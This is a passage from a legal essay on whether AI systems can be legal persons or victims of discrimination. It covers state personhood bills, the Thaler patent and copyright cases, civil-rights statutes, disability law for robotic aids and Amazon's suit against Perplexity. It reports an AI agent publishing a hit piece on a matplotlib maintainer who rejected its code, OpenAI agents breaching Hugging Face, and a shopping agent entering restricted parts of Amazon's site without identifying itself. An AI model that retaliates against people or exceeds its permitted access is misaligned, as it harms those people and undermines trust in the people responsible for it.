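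Laws that deny AI personhood also leave the legal status of companies unchanged, which could be a large gap. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law already lets someone set up a limited liability company, write an operating agreement that puts software in charge, and then withdraw. Other lawyers dispute whether this works. If it does, the company would be an "organization" under North Dakota's definition and could sue, although the software running it could not.

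### Ohio's bill and the states that may follow

Ohio's House Bill 469 would close part of that gap. Its sponsor, Representative Thaddeus Claggett, says that under it AI systems "cannot be spouses, officers, property holders, employees, or employers", according to WVXU's *AI in high schools, in identity theft and in porn* (2026). A company could still use AI to help run its business but could not appoint an AI system as a director. The bill would attribute any assets associated with an AI system to the people or organizations responsible for it. It would also declare AI systems nonsentient for all purposes of Ohio law. That declaration would stop an Ohio court from awarding an AI system damages for distress, although legislation can't settle whether something has feelings.

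The bill had not passed by 9 November 2026. Claggett, who chairs the House committee handling it, said none of the eight AI bills there was ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*. Legislators have until mid-December to pass it. After that the two-year session ends, and someone would have to introduce the bill again.

Legislators from both parties have proposed similar laws. In Oklahoma, the Republican Cody Maynard filed House Bill 3546 in January 2026. I found no report that it passed. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) lists Washington, South Carolina and Missouri among the other states where legislators have proposed or passed such measures. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that the Democrat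 Adrielle Camuel is introducing a bill to prevent AI from being considered a person or used as a shield from criminal liability.

### Would personhood help companies avoid blame?

Claggett says the purpose of his bill is to stop AI from becoming embedded in financial and legal decisions, though it was ridiculed because it would ban marriage to chatbots. Maynard compares AI to a hammer, which has no rights. He also worries that a company whose driverless car crashes will blame the technology.

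The worry is reasonable, but denying AI personhood does little to address it. AI systems are not legal persons now, so a company cannot pass its liability to one. The company can still argue that it took reasonable care and that the system then did something nobody could have predicted. That defence would remain available under Maynard's bill as he describes it, since owning a tool such as a hammer doesn't make someone automatically liable for every injury it causes.

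Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". The section can bar this defense without addressing whether AI is a person. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology is relying on it in a lawsuit against OpenAI, whose agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. The nonprofit alleges that OpenAI violated the state's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

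Some people propose the opposite of Maynard, for much the same reason. A draft bill in Delaware would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), a legal entity run by an AI agent. It could own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name, under official supervision. Spotlight Delaware (2026) expects legislators to introduce the bill next year. The bill's proponents argued in Fortune (2026) that a legal identity gives the law "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". Brensing (2026) also supports legal personhood to close gaps in responsibility, and is developing a pilot that uses limited companies in the European Union.

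Being able to sue an AIC helps an injured person only if the AIC can pay. An AIC with $5,000 in the bank could cause $5 million of damage, and its owners could then say that the company was responsible, not them. Jenkins (2026) asks why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet", the murderous AI in the Terminator films, from liability, and notes that another commentator, Ann Lipton, doubts the protection would work. Compulsory insurance could answer part of this objection, as it does for Pennsylvania's delivery robots. The plan's authorship is another reason for caution. According to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*, one author would run the scheme as a public official and the other founded the company building it.

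### How courts read laws written for humans

Most American states have no law on AI personhood. The best guide to how their courts would rule is a series of cases brought by Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who has spent years seeking legal recognition for his AI systems' output.

Thaler applied for patents on a drinks container and a flashing emergency light, naming his system DABUS as the only inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court rejected the applications because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual". The US Supreme Court had already held, in a case about a different statute, that "individual" ordinarily means a human being. The Patent Act also uses "himself or herself" to refer to the inventor when it describes the oath inventors must swear. The judges did not consider whether DABUS had really invented anything, because the answer would not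 have changed the meaning of the Act.

Thaler's copyright case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), concerned a picture made by another of his systems. The court cited the Copyright Act's references to an author's lifespan and heirs. It also noted that copyright belongs to the author from the start, so an author must be able to own property, and that transferring a copyright requires a signature, which a machine cannot legally give. Thaler argued that companies count as authors of what their employees create. The court answered that Congress wrote a special rule for employers, who are "considered the author" of work that humans made. The US Supreme Court declined to hear either of Thaler's cases.

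Britain's Supreme Court reached the same result on patents in *Thaler v Comptroller-General* (2023). It also rejected Thaler's argument that owning DABUS entitled him to patents on its output. If someone had smashed the computer running DABUS, he could still have claimed for the damage as the computer's owner.

One Australian judge did accept DABUS as an inventor in 2021. He observed that "inventor", like "dishwasher", can mean a person or a thing. Five judges unanimously overturned his decision the following year.

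These rulings are strong evidence about the Moltbook agent's claim for wages, because North Carolina's wage law also uses the word "individual". They matter less for a statute that protects any "person", a word that often includes companies. They matter least for the emotional distress claim, because judges created that tort. No statutory definition prevents them from extending it to an AI system that could prove it had suffered, although Idaho's personhood law would prevent this in that state.

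## The matplotlib complaint and who discrimination law protects

On 10 February 2026, an AI agent offered a small improvement to matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. According to Fuqua's *The Agentic Smack-Down*, the change touched three files and might have saved 25 microseconds each time the code ran. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, turned it down because the maintainers had reserved the task for human beginners.

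The agent went by the name MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on its own online. It published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of gatekeeping, then linked to the post under the rejected code and added, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." Willison (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent later posted an apology. There is no known lawsuit over the rejection, and one would almost certainly fail, for reasons that would also apply to many other AI systems that people turn away.

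### What the maintainers and the operator said

Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had found the possible improvement himself. He spent longer writing up the task than doing it would have taken, because he wanted a new programmer to learn from it. That effort would have been wasted if an agent did the task. The project also required a human to be involved in any new code, to limit the work for its volunteers. An agent can produce code with almost no effort, but a volunteer still has to read it. Another maintainer, Tim Hoffmann, wrote that agents "change the cost balance between generating and reviewing code", as Fuqua reports.

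By June 2026, Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* barred agents from submitting code or commenting on the project. Human contributors could still use AI to understand the existing code or get ideas for a solution, but maintainers would close any AI-generated submission for a beginners' task.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. He called the project a "social experiment" and said he had neither ordered the blog post nor read it before it went up, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. He had given the agent a personality file that called it a "scientific programming God" and told it not to stand down. He apologized to Shambaugh but did not explain why he had left the agent running for six days after the post. Shambaugh believes the agent probably wrote the post unprompted. Willison thought this plausible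 but pointed out that an operator can easily tell an agent to write such a post.

Shambaugh may have had a better claim than the agent did. He could have sued the operator for defamation, although American courts often treat an accusation of prejudice as an opinion, which can't be defamatory. He would have needed to point to a false statement of fact in the post and identify the operator.

About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side. In court, the agent's discrimination claim would fail unless the statute protected the agent and the defendant had treated it worse on a ground the statute forbids.

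### Is an AI agent one of "all persons"?

Congress passed Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to end segregation in places such as hotels, restaurants and theatres. It entitles "all persons" to the full and equal enjoyment of these places without discrimination based on race, colour, religion or national origin, according to U.S. Code's *Public Accommodations* (2023).

Title II doesn't define "person", so a court would start with the Dictionary Act, which supplies default meanings for federal statutes. Under that Act, "person" includes corporations, associations, partnerships and several other kinds of organization "as well as individuals". Courts usually read an unlisted item into a list only if it resembles the others, and everything on this list is either a human being or an organization through which people act together. That would weaken the argument the agent's lawyer could make,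 that the word "include" leaves room for more.

Even an organization on the Dictionary Act's list can fail to count as a person. In *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993), a council of prisoners wanted to sue over the end of free tobacco for poor inmates. The warden did not let the council hold money, so it asked to use a federal law that excuses a "person" who can't afford court fees. The council lost by five votes to four, even though it was an association, which the Act mentions by name.

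Souter, writing for the majority, relied on the phrase "unless the context indicates otherwise" in the Dictionary Act. He found four signs that Congress meant only human beings. The fee law referred to poverty, which is a human condition. It required a sworn statement, and an organization can't take an oath. Congress appeared to assume that many applicants would have no lawyer, but organizations generally need one to appear in federal court. The law gave judges no way to decide when an organization is too poor to pay.

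Title II has similar signs that it protects only humans. Race and religion are human characteristics, and a machine doesn't need a hotel bed or a meal. Souter accepted that the broad meaning should prevail where a narrow one would substantially frustrate a statute's purpose, but excluding software doesn't frustrate Title II's purpose of letting Black Americans eat, sleep and travel where white Americans could.

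Section 1981, which dates from the Civil Rights Act of 1866, also gives "all persons" the same right to make and enforce contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens". An AI agent can't hold a contractual right of its own. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets software form a contract without a human reviewing it, but the parties to that contract are the people or companies using the software.

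Title VII of the 1964 Act, which covers employment, is even clearer. It defines an employer as a "person", a term that includes companies, but it protects "any individual" from discrimination at work. "Individual" usually means a human being, as it did in Stephen Thaler's patent case. Rathbun was also unpaid, and most federal courts don't count even unpaid human volunteers as employees.

California's Unruh Civil Rights Act protects "all persons within the jurisdiction of this state". The state's Civil Code defines "person" to include corporations and natural persons, but doesn't mention machines. A judge could in theory include them, since the definition is not exhaustive, but would be creating a new kind of legal person, which the Oregon judges declined to do for Justice the horse. In Idaho, North Dakota or Utah, a judge would also face laws denying AI personhood.

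### A ground that no statute lists

In most discrimination cases, the plaintiff struggles to prove why the defendant acted. Rathbun would not have, since the maintainers said they had closed the submission because it came from an AI agent. But none of these statutes forbids that. Title II covers race, color, religion and national origin, Title VII adds sex, and Section 1981 covers race.

The Unruh Act gives the agent its best chance of a claim. It lists more than a dozen grounds, from sex and race to primary language and immigration status, and California's courts have treated the list as examples. In *In re Cox* (1970), a shopping centre had ordered out a man who was talking to a long-haired, unconventionally dressed friend. The California Supreme Court held that the Act forbids all arbitrary discrimination by a business. In *Marina Point v. Wolfson* (1982), the court stopped a landlord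 from excluding families with children, although the Act didn't mention them.

The court became more cautious in *Harris v. Capital Growth Investors* (1991), where a landlord accepted only tenants whose income was at least three times the rent. The court upheld the policy and said that judges should add a ground only if it is a personal characteristic like those already on the list. It said they should also consider whether the business has a legitimate reason for its policy, and the consequences of allowing such claims. In *Koebke v. Bernardo Heights Country Club* (2005), the court described personal characteristics as traits, conditions, decisions or choices "fundamental to a person's identity, beliefs and self-definition".

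A lawyer for an AI agent could use that reasoning. Being artificial is at least as basic to the agent as being married is to a couple, and the agent can't change it. But the court was describing what matters to a person, so this argument works only if the agent has already passed the first test. The maintainers also had a legitimate reason for their policy, since they wanted to train beginners and had limited time to review code. If a court added artificiality to the characteristics the Act protects, websites throughout California could face claims for blocking bots.

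Shambaugh says the maintainers later found the improvement too fragile and too dependent on the particular machine to accept from anybody. A reason discovered afterwards doesn't normally excuse discrimination. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), the US Supreme Court let a fired secretary pursue an age discrimination claim even though her employer later learned she had copied confidential papers. But it said such a discovery can limit what the plaintiff recovers. Under that rule, Rathbun would have almost no loss to compensate, because nobody was going to use the code or pay for it.

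If a plaintiff wins under the Unruh Act, the court must award at least $4,000 for each offence, however small the loss. It can award up to three times the actual damages, plus legal fees. Title II offers no damages. The US Supreme Court noted in *Newman v. Piggie Park* (1968), a case about a barbecue chain that refused to serve Black customers, that a plaintiff can get only an order to stop the discrimination.

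### The volunteer project and the café

Title II and the Unruh Act also apply only to certain places or businesses. Title II covers hotels, restaurants, petrol stations and places of entertainment. In *Noah v. AOL Time Warner* (2003), a Muslim subscriber sued because AOL had not stopped other users from abusing Muslims in its chat rooms. A federal judge in Virginia dismissed his Title II claim, partly because a chat room is not a physical place. A page for submitting code is not a physical place either.

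The Unruh Act covers "all business establishments of every kind whatsoever", which can include charities. The California Supreme Court applied it to a boys' club in Santa Cruz that refused to admit girls, but in 1998 the court held that a Boy Scouts council was not a business establishment when it decided who could be a member. Matplotlib charges nothing and runs on volunteers, so a court could decide either way on whether it is a business establishment.

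The maintainers also probably didn't deny Rathbun any service. Anyone can download the library, copy its code and publish an altered version, and nothing in the episode stopped the agent's operator from doing so. The maintainers refused only to put the agent's changes in their own version, which is more like a magazine rejecting an article than a business refusing to serve a customer.

These doubts don't arise when a café turns away a delivery robot. Restaurants are the classic public accommodation under Title II, and a café in California is clearly a business establishment. But if the manager says, "No robots in here," the robot still fails both tests, because it is not a person and the law does not forbid the manager's reason.

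If the robot's operator is a company, however, it may count as a person, and it can argue that the café refused to deal with it. But the café objected to the company's equipment, much as it might bar a courier firm's riders from bringing their bicycles inside. If the café had promised a delivery platform that it would hand orders to robots, the platform could sue for breach of contract without alleging discrimination.

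Someone could even reject an AI system because of race. If a restaurant manager takes telephone bookings from AI agents but hangs up on one because its synthetic voice sounds Black to him, he has acted on a ground that Title II forbids. The agent would still have no claim, since it isn't a person and was booking the table for someone else, but the human diner might have one.

### Companies that sued over race

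The best argument for the agent is that companies are artificial too, and American courts have allowed them to sue for race discrimination even though they have no skin colour or ancestors. If a company can be a victim of discrimination, it isn't obvious why an AI agent can't.

In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing* (1977), the US Supreme Court remarked that a corporation "has no racial identity" and so could not be the direct target of racial discrimination. The remark wasn't necessary to the decision, and lower courts have worked around it. Thinket, a technology contractor, was certified by the government as minority-owned, and its shareholders were all African-American. It alleged that Sun Microsystems had refused it business because of their race. In *Thinket Ink Information Resources, Inc. v. Sun Microsystems, Inc.* (2004), the Ninth Circuit held that a company can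 sue under Section 1981 if it has suffered harm from discrimination or has acquired an "imputed racial identity". The court did not decide whether Sun had discriminated.

Ten years later, another appeals court applied the idea to Title VI, which forbids discrimination in federally funded programmes. Carnell, a minority-owned builder, had won a contract for low-income housing in Danville, Virginia, but fell out with the local housing authority after long delays, according to National Law Review's *Fourth Circuit Holds Minority-Owned Corporation Can Bring Race Discrimination Suit* (2014). The court let Carnell bring its race claim. It also found that the trial judge had admitted unfairly prejudicial evidence, according to Justia's *Carnell Construction Corp. v. Danville RHA* (2014). The same court has since held that a company doesn't need to be officially certified as minority-owned to have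 a racial identity. That case involved a city that went back on an economic development loan, according to the North Carolina Bar Association's *City's Renege On Economic Development Loan Insightful On Employment Issues*.

The law on when a company can sue for racial discrimination isn't settled. Bailyn, in *A Critical Race Theorist Account of Corporate Racial Standing*, calls it a "patchwork" and wants the Supreme Court to resolve the question. But none of the competing theories helps an AI agent much.

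Thinket was already a legal person when it alleged discrimination. It could own property, sign contracts and sue, so the judges had to decide whether a legal person of that kind could claim racial discrimination. In Rathbun's case, a court would first have to decide whether Rathbun is a legal person at all.

The race in these cases also came from human beings. Thinket's racial identity came from its shareholders, and Sun had allegedly refused to deal with the company because of their race. An AI agent turned away for being artificial doesn't get that characteristic from any person. If a café refused a company's robots because the company's owners were Black, the company could rely on Thinket's case, and it wouldn't matter that the café had refused robots.

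Another appeals court offered a looser theory, which Thomas adopted as an alternative. The court said that judges should ask whether a company can suffer harm from discrimination, rather than whether it has a race. This is the most promising theory for an AI agent, because it does not require the plaintiff to have a protected characteristic. But the harm must still come from discrimination the statute forbids, and Section 1981 forbids only racial discrimination.

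There was also a practical reason to let companies sue. When a customer breaks a contract with a company because its owner is Black, the owner usually can't sue because the contract belongs to the company. If the company can't sue either, the customer avoids liability. Thomas quoted an earlier judge who found it hard to believe that the Supreme Court would want that result. There is no similar gap when someone rejects an AI agent, because any contract belongs to the operator or user, who can sue over it.

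The Supreme Court showed how strict this rule is in *Domino's Pizza, Inc. v. McDonald* (2006). John McDonald, a Black businessman, was the only shareholder of a company that had agreed to build four restaurants in Las Vegas for Domino's. He alleged that Domino's broke the contracts because of his race and that one of its representatives told him, "I don't like dealing with you people anyway." His company went bankrupt and settled its contract claim for $45,000. McDonald then sued for his own losses, including distress and humiliation.

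McDonald lost 8–0. The Court held that a plaintiff under Section 1981 must have rights under the contract or have been trying to obtain them. McDonald had negotiated and signed the contracts, but only on his company's behalf. The Court said the right to make contracts did not include "the insignificant right to act as an agent for someone else's contracting".

That sentence describes most of what AI agents do, since an agent that books a hotel room or orders epoxy for a countertop business is acting for someone else. Even if Congress made AI agents legal persons and a hotel rejected one on racial grounds, the agent would have no claim under Section 1981 unless it had wanted the room for itself. The Court rejected McDonald's claim even though he was a human being who said he had been humiliated.

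### Britain and the European Union

The Equality Act 2010, which covers England, Wales and Scotland, has nine protected characteristics: age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation. The list is closed, so British judges cannot add a ground as California judges can. The Act reaches further than American law in one respect, because it covers free services to the public as well as paid ones. A volunteer project would therefore find it harder to avoid the Act, but a claimant would still have to show that a chance to contribute code is a service.

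Companies can also sue for discrimination in Britain. In *EAD Solicitors v Abrams* (2015), a solicitor approaching his firm's retirement age had set up a company, which took his place as a member of the firm. The firm later objected to the company's continued membership. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the company could claim age discrimination, although a company has no age in the relevant sense. As in Thinket's case, the protected characteristic belonged to the human being behind the company.

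The European Union's directives follow the same pattern. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers employment and services. Its preamble says that it is important to protect "all natural persons", and that countries should also, where appropriate, protect legal persons that suffer discrimination because of their members' racial or ethnic origin. Other directives cover sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, some of them only at work.

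The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights looks more open, since it forbids discrimination on "any ground such as" those it lists. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of a Danish childminder who said he had lost his job because of his weight. It held that EU law contains no general ban on discrimination at work because of obesity, although obesity can sometimes amount to a disability. Since the court would not add a ground for a human worker, it is unlikely to add one for software.

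### Could smashing a robot be a hate crime?

A hate crime is usually an ordinary offence that carries a heavier penalty because the offender chose the victim out of prejudice. The main federal statute, passed in 2009, doesn't cover attacks on robots because it requires the offender to cause bodily injury to a "person" or to try to do so with a weapon or fire.

California's hate-crime law defines "victim" much more broadly, to include an entity, a library, a meeting hall or a place of worship. Property damage can therefore qualify, whether or not the target can suffer. But the offender must still have acted because of a listed characteristic, such as race, nationality, religion, disability or sexual orientation.

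The caption on the Sacramento video, "Protecting the world from AI", would give a prosecutor good evidence of hostility towards a technology, but that isn't a protected characteristic. If the three men had attacked the robot because they believed Mexican workers were steering it remotely, the same damage might be a hate crime, because nationality is protected. It wouldn't matter whether they had damaged a robot or a van.

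In English law, racially or religiously aggravated criminal damage is a separate offence under the Crime and Disorder Act 1998. If the offender showed hostility at the time, the Act treats the owner of the damaged property as the victim. A man who kicks a shopkeeper's delivery robot while shouting racial abuse at the shopkeeper could be guilty of this offence, but abusing the robot for being a robot would not make the damage racially or religiously aggravated.

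Legislatures can add unusual grounds to hate-crime laws. In 2016, Louisiana extended its law to attacks motivated by the victim's job as a police officer or firefighter. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred, objected that such laws should cover only traits that people can't or shouldn't have to change. An AI can't change being artificial, but that standard is about people. A legislature could easily write a law against attacking robots out of hatred for AI, but it would mainly punish the attacker's opinion of a technology, and vandalism law already covers the damage.

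### Should being artificial become a protected ground?

Legislatures have added new protected grounds several times. Congress added disability in 1990 and genetic information in 2008. Michigan has banned discrimination based on height and weight since the 1970s, and New York City banned it in 2023. A legislature could also add artificial origin, but unless another law made AI systems legal persons, the new ground would protect nobody except perhaps people with artificial limbs or implants.

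Rathbun's slogan, "Judge the code, not the coder", is the simplest argument for adding it. The slogan resembles a principle behind much of discrimination law, that a decision should depend on the merits of the work and not on an irrelevant characteristic of the person who did it. If an AI agent and a human submit identical code, rejecting only one looks arbitrary.

But who submitted the code mattered in this case, because the maintainers were offering a lesson as well as asking for code. A programme for beginners can turn away an expert without insulting experts. Fuqua adds that maintainers need to know who will answer questions about the code and repair it later. The difference between people and machines also matters in many other places. Banks check that a person is opening an account, ticket sites block bots that would buy every seat, and dating services want their members to be real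 people. The law would need exceptions for all of these, and the exceptions would probably outnumber the cases in which the rule applied.

Discrimination law also has purposes besides rewarding merit. When the US Supreme Court upheld Title II in *Heart of Atlanta Motel v. United States* (1964), it noted that Congress wanted to address the "deprivation of personal dignity" that comes with being turned away. Black travellers could drive for hours without finding anywhere that would let them sleep. Other supporters of these laws focus on whole groups, because many small refusals can keep a group poor and powerless. An AI agent that is refused does not lose a place to sleep or a livelihood, and there is no settled evidence that it can feel humiliated.

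That could change. If an AI system had interests of its own and could suffer from exclusion, it would be hard to justify ignoring this just because someone built the system. But people who take this possibility seriously don't have to start with discrimination law. Such a system would need protection from being deleted by its owner before a right to enter a café would be much use to it.

Some opponents worry that adding machines would dilute the protection of people. Courts and civil rights agencies have limited time, and comparing a rejected code submission to a segregated lunch counter may make the public take segregation less seriously. The concern about time is stronger than the one about public attitudes. People made similar predictions about earlier additions, and protecting workers against age discrimination did not obviously make racial discrimination more acceptable. But those additions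 covered human beings, who can each bring only so many complaints, so they are weaker evidence about how much time complaints involving machines would take.

If California added artificial origin to the Unruh Act and let AI agents sue, an operator could multiply claims by copying its software. It could send 1,000 copies of an agent to a restaurant's booking page and, if the page blocked them all, claim the $4,000 minimum for each, a total of $4 million before legal fees. California already has trouble with people who file disability access claims in bulk, and charges some of the most frequent filers an extra $1,000 per case. A court might refuse to count each copy separately, but the legislature would need to write a rule for deciding how many victims there were.

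There may still be good reasons to make businesses deal with AI agents, for instance if customers come to depend on them. A legislature can require that for the customers' sake, without deciding whether an agent has been wronged. New Jersey similarly requires most shops to accept cash, mainly for the benefit of customers who have no bank card.

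## People turned away because of their AI agent or robotic aid

A business that objects only to a machine can still wrong the person who depends on it. Steve Mann, a computer science professor at the University of Toronto, says this happened to him on 1 July 2012, when he took his family to a McDonald's on the Champs-Élysées in Paris. He was wearing his EyeTap, a computer vision system he invented to help people see better. Silicon UK's *McDonald’s Denies Paris Staff Assaulted Canadian Cyborg* reports that the device was attached to his skull and that he said nobody could remove it without "special tools".

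### Two accounts of a lunch in Paris

Mann says he showed staff a letter from his doctor and they let him keep his EyeTap on. According to his account in The Varsity (2012), three other employees then tried to pull it off, tore up his documents and pushed him into the street. He says the device doesn't normally keep its images, but the damage made it save several pictures of the incident.

McDonald's said it interviewed the staff individually and that all of them described a polite conversation with no physical altercation. They also denied damaging Steve Mann's belongings, according to Consumerist's *McDonald’s Denies There Was A Physical Altercation With Scientist Wearing Computer Glasses* (2012). Laptop Mag's *Exclusive: Cyborg Steve Mann Details Alleged McDonald's Assault* reports that Mann replied with a photograph that appears to show an employee grabbing his glasses. If it does, the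 staff were wrong to say there was no physical altercation, though a still photograph can't show how the glasses broke.

Both sides agree that Mann had to leave and roughly agree on why. The company told the Associated Press (2012) that its workers feared he was recording people. Mann recalled one of the men mentioning that cameras weren't allowed.

In a post quoted in Make's *Assault for wearing Digital Eye Glass?* (2012), Mann wrote that he lacked the resources to take on a multinational company in a distant country. He told KurzweilAI, in *First attack on a cyborg*, that he wanted the device fixed, not money, and that neither the Paris police nor McDonald's had responded. No report of a lawsuit, prosecution or settlement has turned up.

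If staff did break the device while pulling at it, Mann had a claim for the damage and the assault, whatever the restaurant's policy on cameras. A discrimination claim would have been harder. France's Penal Code makes it a crime for a business open to the public to refuse service because of a disability, but the restaurant would have said that it objected to a camera. Mann would also have had to show that he wore the EyeTap because of a disability, since the law does not cover someone with ordinary eyesight who wears one to see even better.

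### What the Americans with Disabilities Act requires

Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) covers shops, restaurants and other public accommodations. It protects people with an impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, such as seeing or walking, and requires businesses to make reasonable modifications to their policies when a disabled customer needs them. A café that bans robots may therefore have to make an exception for a disabled customer who needs one.

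The US Supreme Court applied this duty to the use of a machine in *PGA Tour v. Martin* (2001). Casey Martin, a professional golfer, had a circulatory disorder that made walking a course painful and dangerous. The tour required players to walk and refused to let him ride in a golf cart. The Court ruled 7–2 for Martin, holding that a cart would not fundamentally alter the tournament because golf is mainly about hitting the ball.

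The Justice Department has more specific rules for animals. Its regulations define a service animal as a dog individually trained to do work or perform tasks for a disabled person. Staff may ask whether the person needs the dog because of a disability and what it has been trained to do, but they can't require documentation. Dogs that only provide comfort don't qualify, and neither do other species. A separate provision requires businesses to make reasonable modifications for trained miniature horses, taking into account the horse's size and weight, whether its handler can control it, whether it is housebroken and whether it would compromise safety.

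The regulations also protect the use of wheelchairs more strongly than that of other powered mobility devices. People with mobility disabilities can take a wheelchair anywhere that pedestrians can go. The definition of a wheelchair includes any powered device designed mainly to help such people get around, so it probably covers a robotic exoskeleton that lets a paralysed person walk. A business must also allow other powered devices that they use to get around, such as Segways, unless it can show that this type of device can't operate safely there, given its size and speed, the crowds and the layout of the building.

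In *Baughman v. Walt Disney World* (2012), a woman with muscular dystrophy wanted to use a Segway at Disneyland, which allowed only wheelchairs and scooters. Disney argued that a Segway wasn't "necessary" because she could use a scooter. The Ninth Circuit rejected this reading of the word, noting that a paraplegic could enter a courthouse by dragging himself up the steps. It let her claim go ahead, but said Disney might still have good safety reasons to exclude Segways.

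A business has two main defences. It can show that the modification would fundamentally alter what it offers, or that the aid conflicts with a legitimate safety requirement. Safety rules must rest on actual risks, not on speculation or stereotypes, so videos of robots falling over aren't enough to justify turning one away. Even if a business must admit a robot, it doesn't have to provide personal devices or services, such as charging the robot's battery or carrying it upstairs.

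### A guide robot, a remote visitor and a humanoid

A four-legged robot that leads a blind woman through a supermarket is not a service animal, and the rule for Segways doesn't clearly cover it, because the robot guides her without carrying her. She would have to rely on the general duty to make reasonable modifications. Turning her away would probably breach that duty, because the robot does a guide dog's job without raising concerns about allergies or hygiene, and a supermarket already has room for trolleys. The store could insist that the robot move at walking pace, and it could exclude a robot that kept running into people.

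The store might offer an employee to guide her instead. That would help if the robot had broken down, but under the Ninth Circuit's approach it's a poor reason to exclude a working robot, since other customers can browse without an employee accompanying them.

A man who can't leave his bed might want to tour a museum by steering a telepresence robot, which carries a camera and a screen so that he can look around and talk to people there. The museum could argue that he isn't visiting. But in *Rendon v. Valleycrest Productions* (2002), a federal appeals court let disabled people sue over a telephone quiz that chose contestants for *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire*, even though they had never reached the studio. The court held that Title III also covers barriers that keep people from getting there.

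That ruling helps the man, although the plaintiffs wanted to get inside and he wants to take part remotely. If the museum lets visitors make video calls on their phones, it would struggle to justify refusing his robot on a quiet weekday, especially if he pays for admission. A cinema has a much better defence, because the robot would transmit the film to his home. Most places fall between these two, and courts have given them little guidance.

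A general-purpose humanoid is the hardest machine to classify. The same model might carry shopping for a woman with severe arthritis and for a man who dislikes carrying bags, but only the woman has a claim. A device doesn't have to be designed for disabled people to qualify as an aid, as Martin's golf cart shows. A spacious supermarket would probably break the law by excluding her humanoid unless it had evidence of danger. A crowded café could more easily turn it away, because a heavy machine that loses its balance could hurt someone. The café might then have to bring her order to a table by the door. If she wanted the humanoid only for company, a court would probably treat it like a dog that only provides comfort.

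Cameras raise privacy problems for all three machines. A business can apply a real privacy rule in a changing room, but it would have trouble defending a ban on a guide robot's cameras in a dining room where other customers have phone cameras. It could reasonably ask the user to turn off recording if the robot can still navigate.

A customer who wins under Title III of the ADA gets an order to change the policy, plus legal fees, but no damages. To get the order, she must show a real threat of being turned away again, which would be difficult for a tourist who doesn't plan to return. In California she can also recover damages, because a violation of the ADA also violates the state's Unruh Act, which sets a minimum award of $4,000.

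In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires businesses to make reasonable adjustments for disabled customers, including online. It also forbids treating someone unfavourably because of something arising from their disability, such as their need for a guide robot, unless the business can justify it. Courts can award compensation for injured feelings, so a customer who is turned away could recover money for the humiliation.

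### If a stranger breaks the aid

Title III binds businesses, not passers-by, so if a stranger in Los Angeles smashes a blind woman's guide robot on the pavement, her main claim is in tort. Like any owner, she can recover the cost of repairing it or its value before the attack, but she has also lost the help it gave her.

Suppose the robot was worth $6,000 and takes four weeks to replace. She misses three days of work at $200 a day before she finds a human guide, then pays the guide $60 a day for the remaining 17 working days. Her compensation would be $7,620, made up of $6,000 for the robot and $1,620 for losses caused by being without it. She must take reasonable steps to limit those losses, so if she can safely walk to work with a cane, a court may refuse to award her the cost of the guide.

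She could also ask for the cost of training a replacement if the robot had spent months learning her routes and nobody had backed up that data.

She can also recover for her own injuries if she falls. Even if she doesn't, the attack may count as battery, because the law can treat an object in someone's hand as part of their body. In *Fisher v. Carrousel Motor Hotel* (1967), the manager of a club in a Texas hotel snatched a plate from a Black mathematician and shouted that the club wouldn't serve him. The Texas Supreme Court held that this was battery even though nobody touched his body, and allowed $400 for his humiliation and $500 in punitive damages. A guide robot's handle is much like the plate, and an EyeTap attached to the wearer's skull is an even clearer case.

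The man steering a telepresence robot from his bed can't use that argument, since the attacker is miles from his body. He might rely on *Plotnik v. Meihaus* (2012), in which a California appeal court let a couple recover for their distress after a neighbour hit their dog with a bat. Their claim was also for damage to property, but a court could limit the ruling to animals.

California has another law that could help both of them. Under section 54.3 of the Civil Code, anyone who interferes with a disabled person's right to use public places owes at least $1,000, plus legal fees. Stopping a guide dog from doing its work is only one example of interference under the section, and stopping a guide robot could well be another. The legal fees may matter more than the $1,000, because without them the woman could spend most of her $7,620 on a lawyer.

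### Amazon against Perplexity's shopping agent

The dispute over people's use of machines has so far taken a different form online. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional AI agent, the Assistant. A customer can ask the Assistant to find something on Amazon, log in to her account and buy it. Amazon wants Perplexity to stop this.

Amazon (2025) complained in a letter of 31 October 2025 that Perplexity had agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies reached a deal, but had later reversed that decision. Amazon sued the following month. The store's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay out of the parts of the site that need a login, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Perplexity's Assistant did not identify itself, and it entered those parts of the site.

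Perplexity argues that an agent working for a user should be able to go wherever the user can. It calls Comet the user's authorized representative, according to JOLT Digest. It also accused Amazon of "litigious bullying" in a post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025). Perplexity suggests that Amazon is really worried about advertising, because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see ads, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

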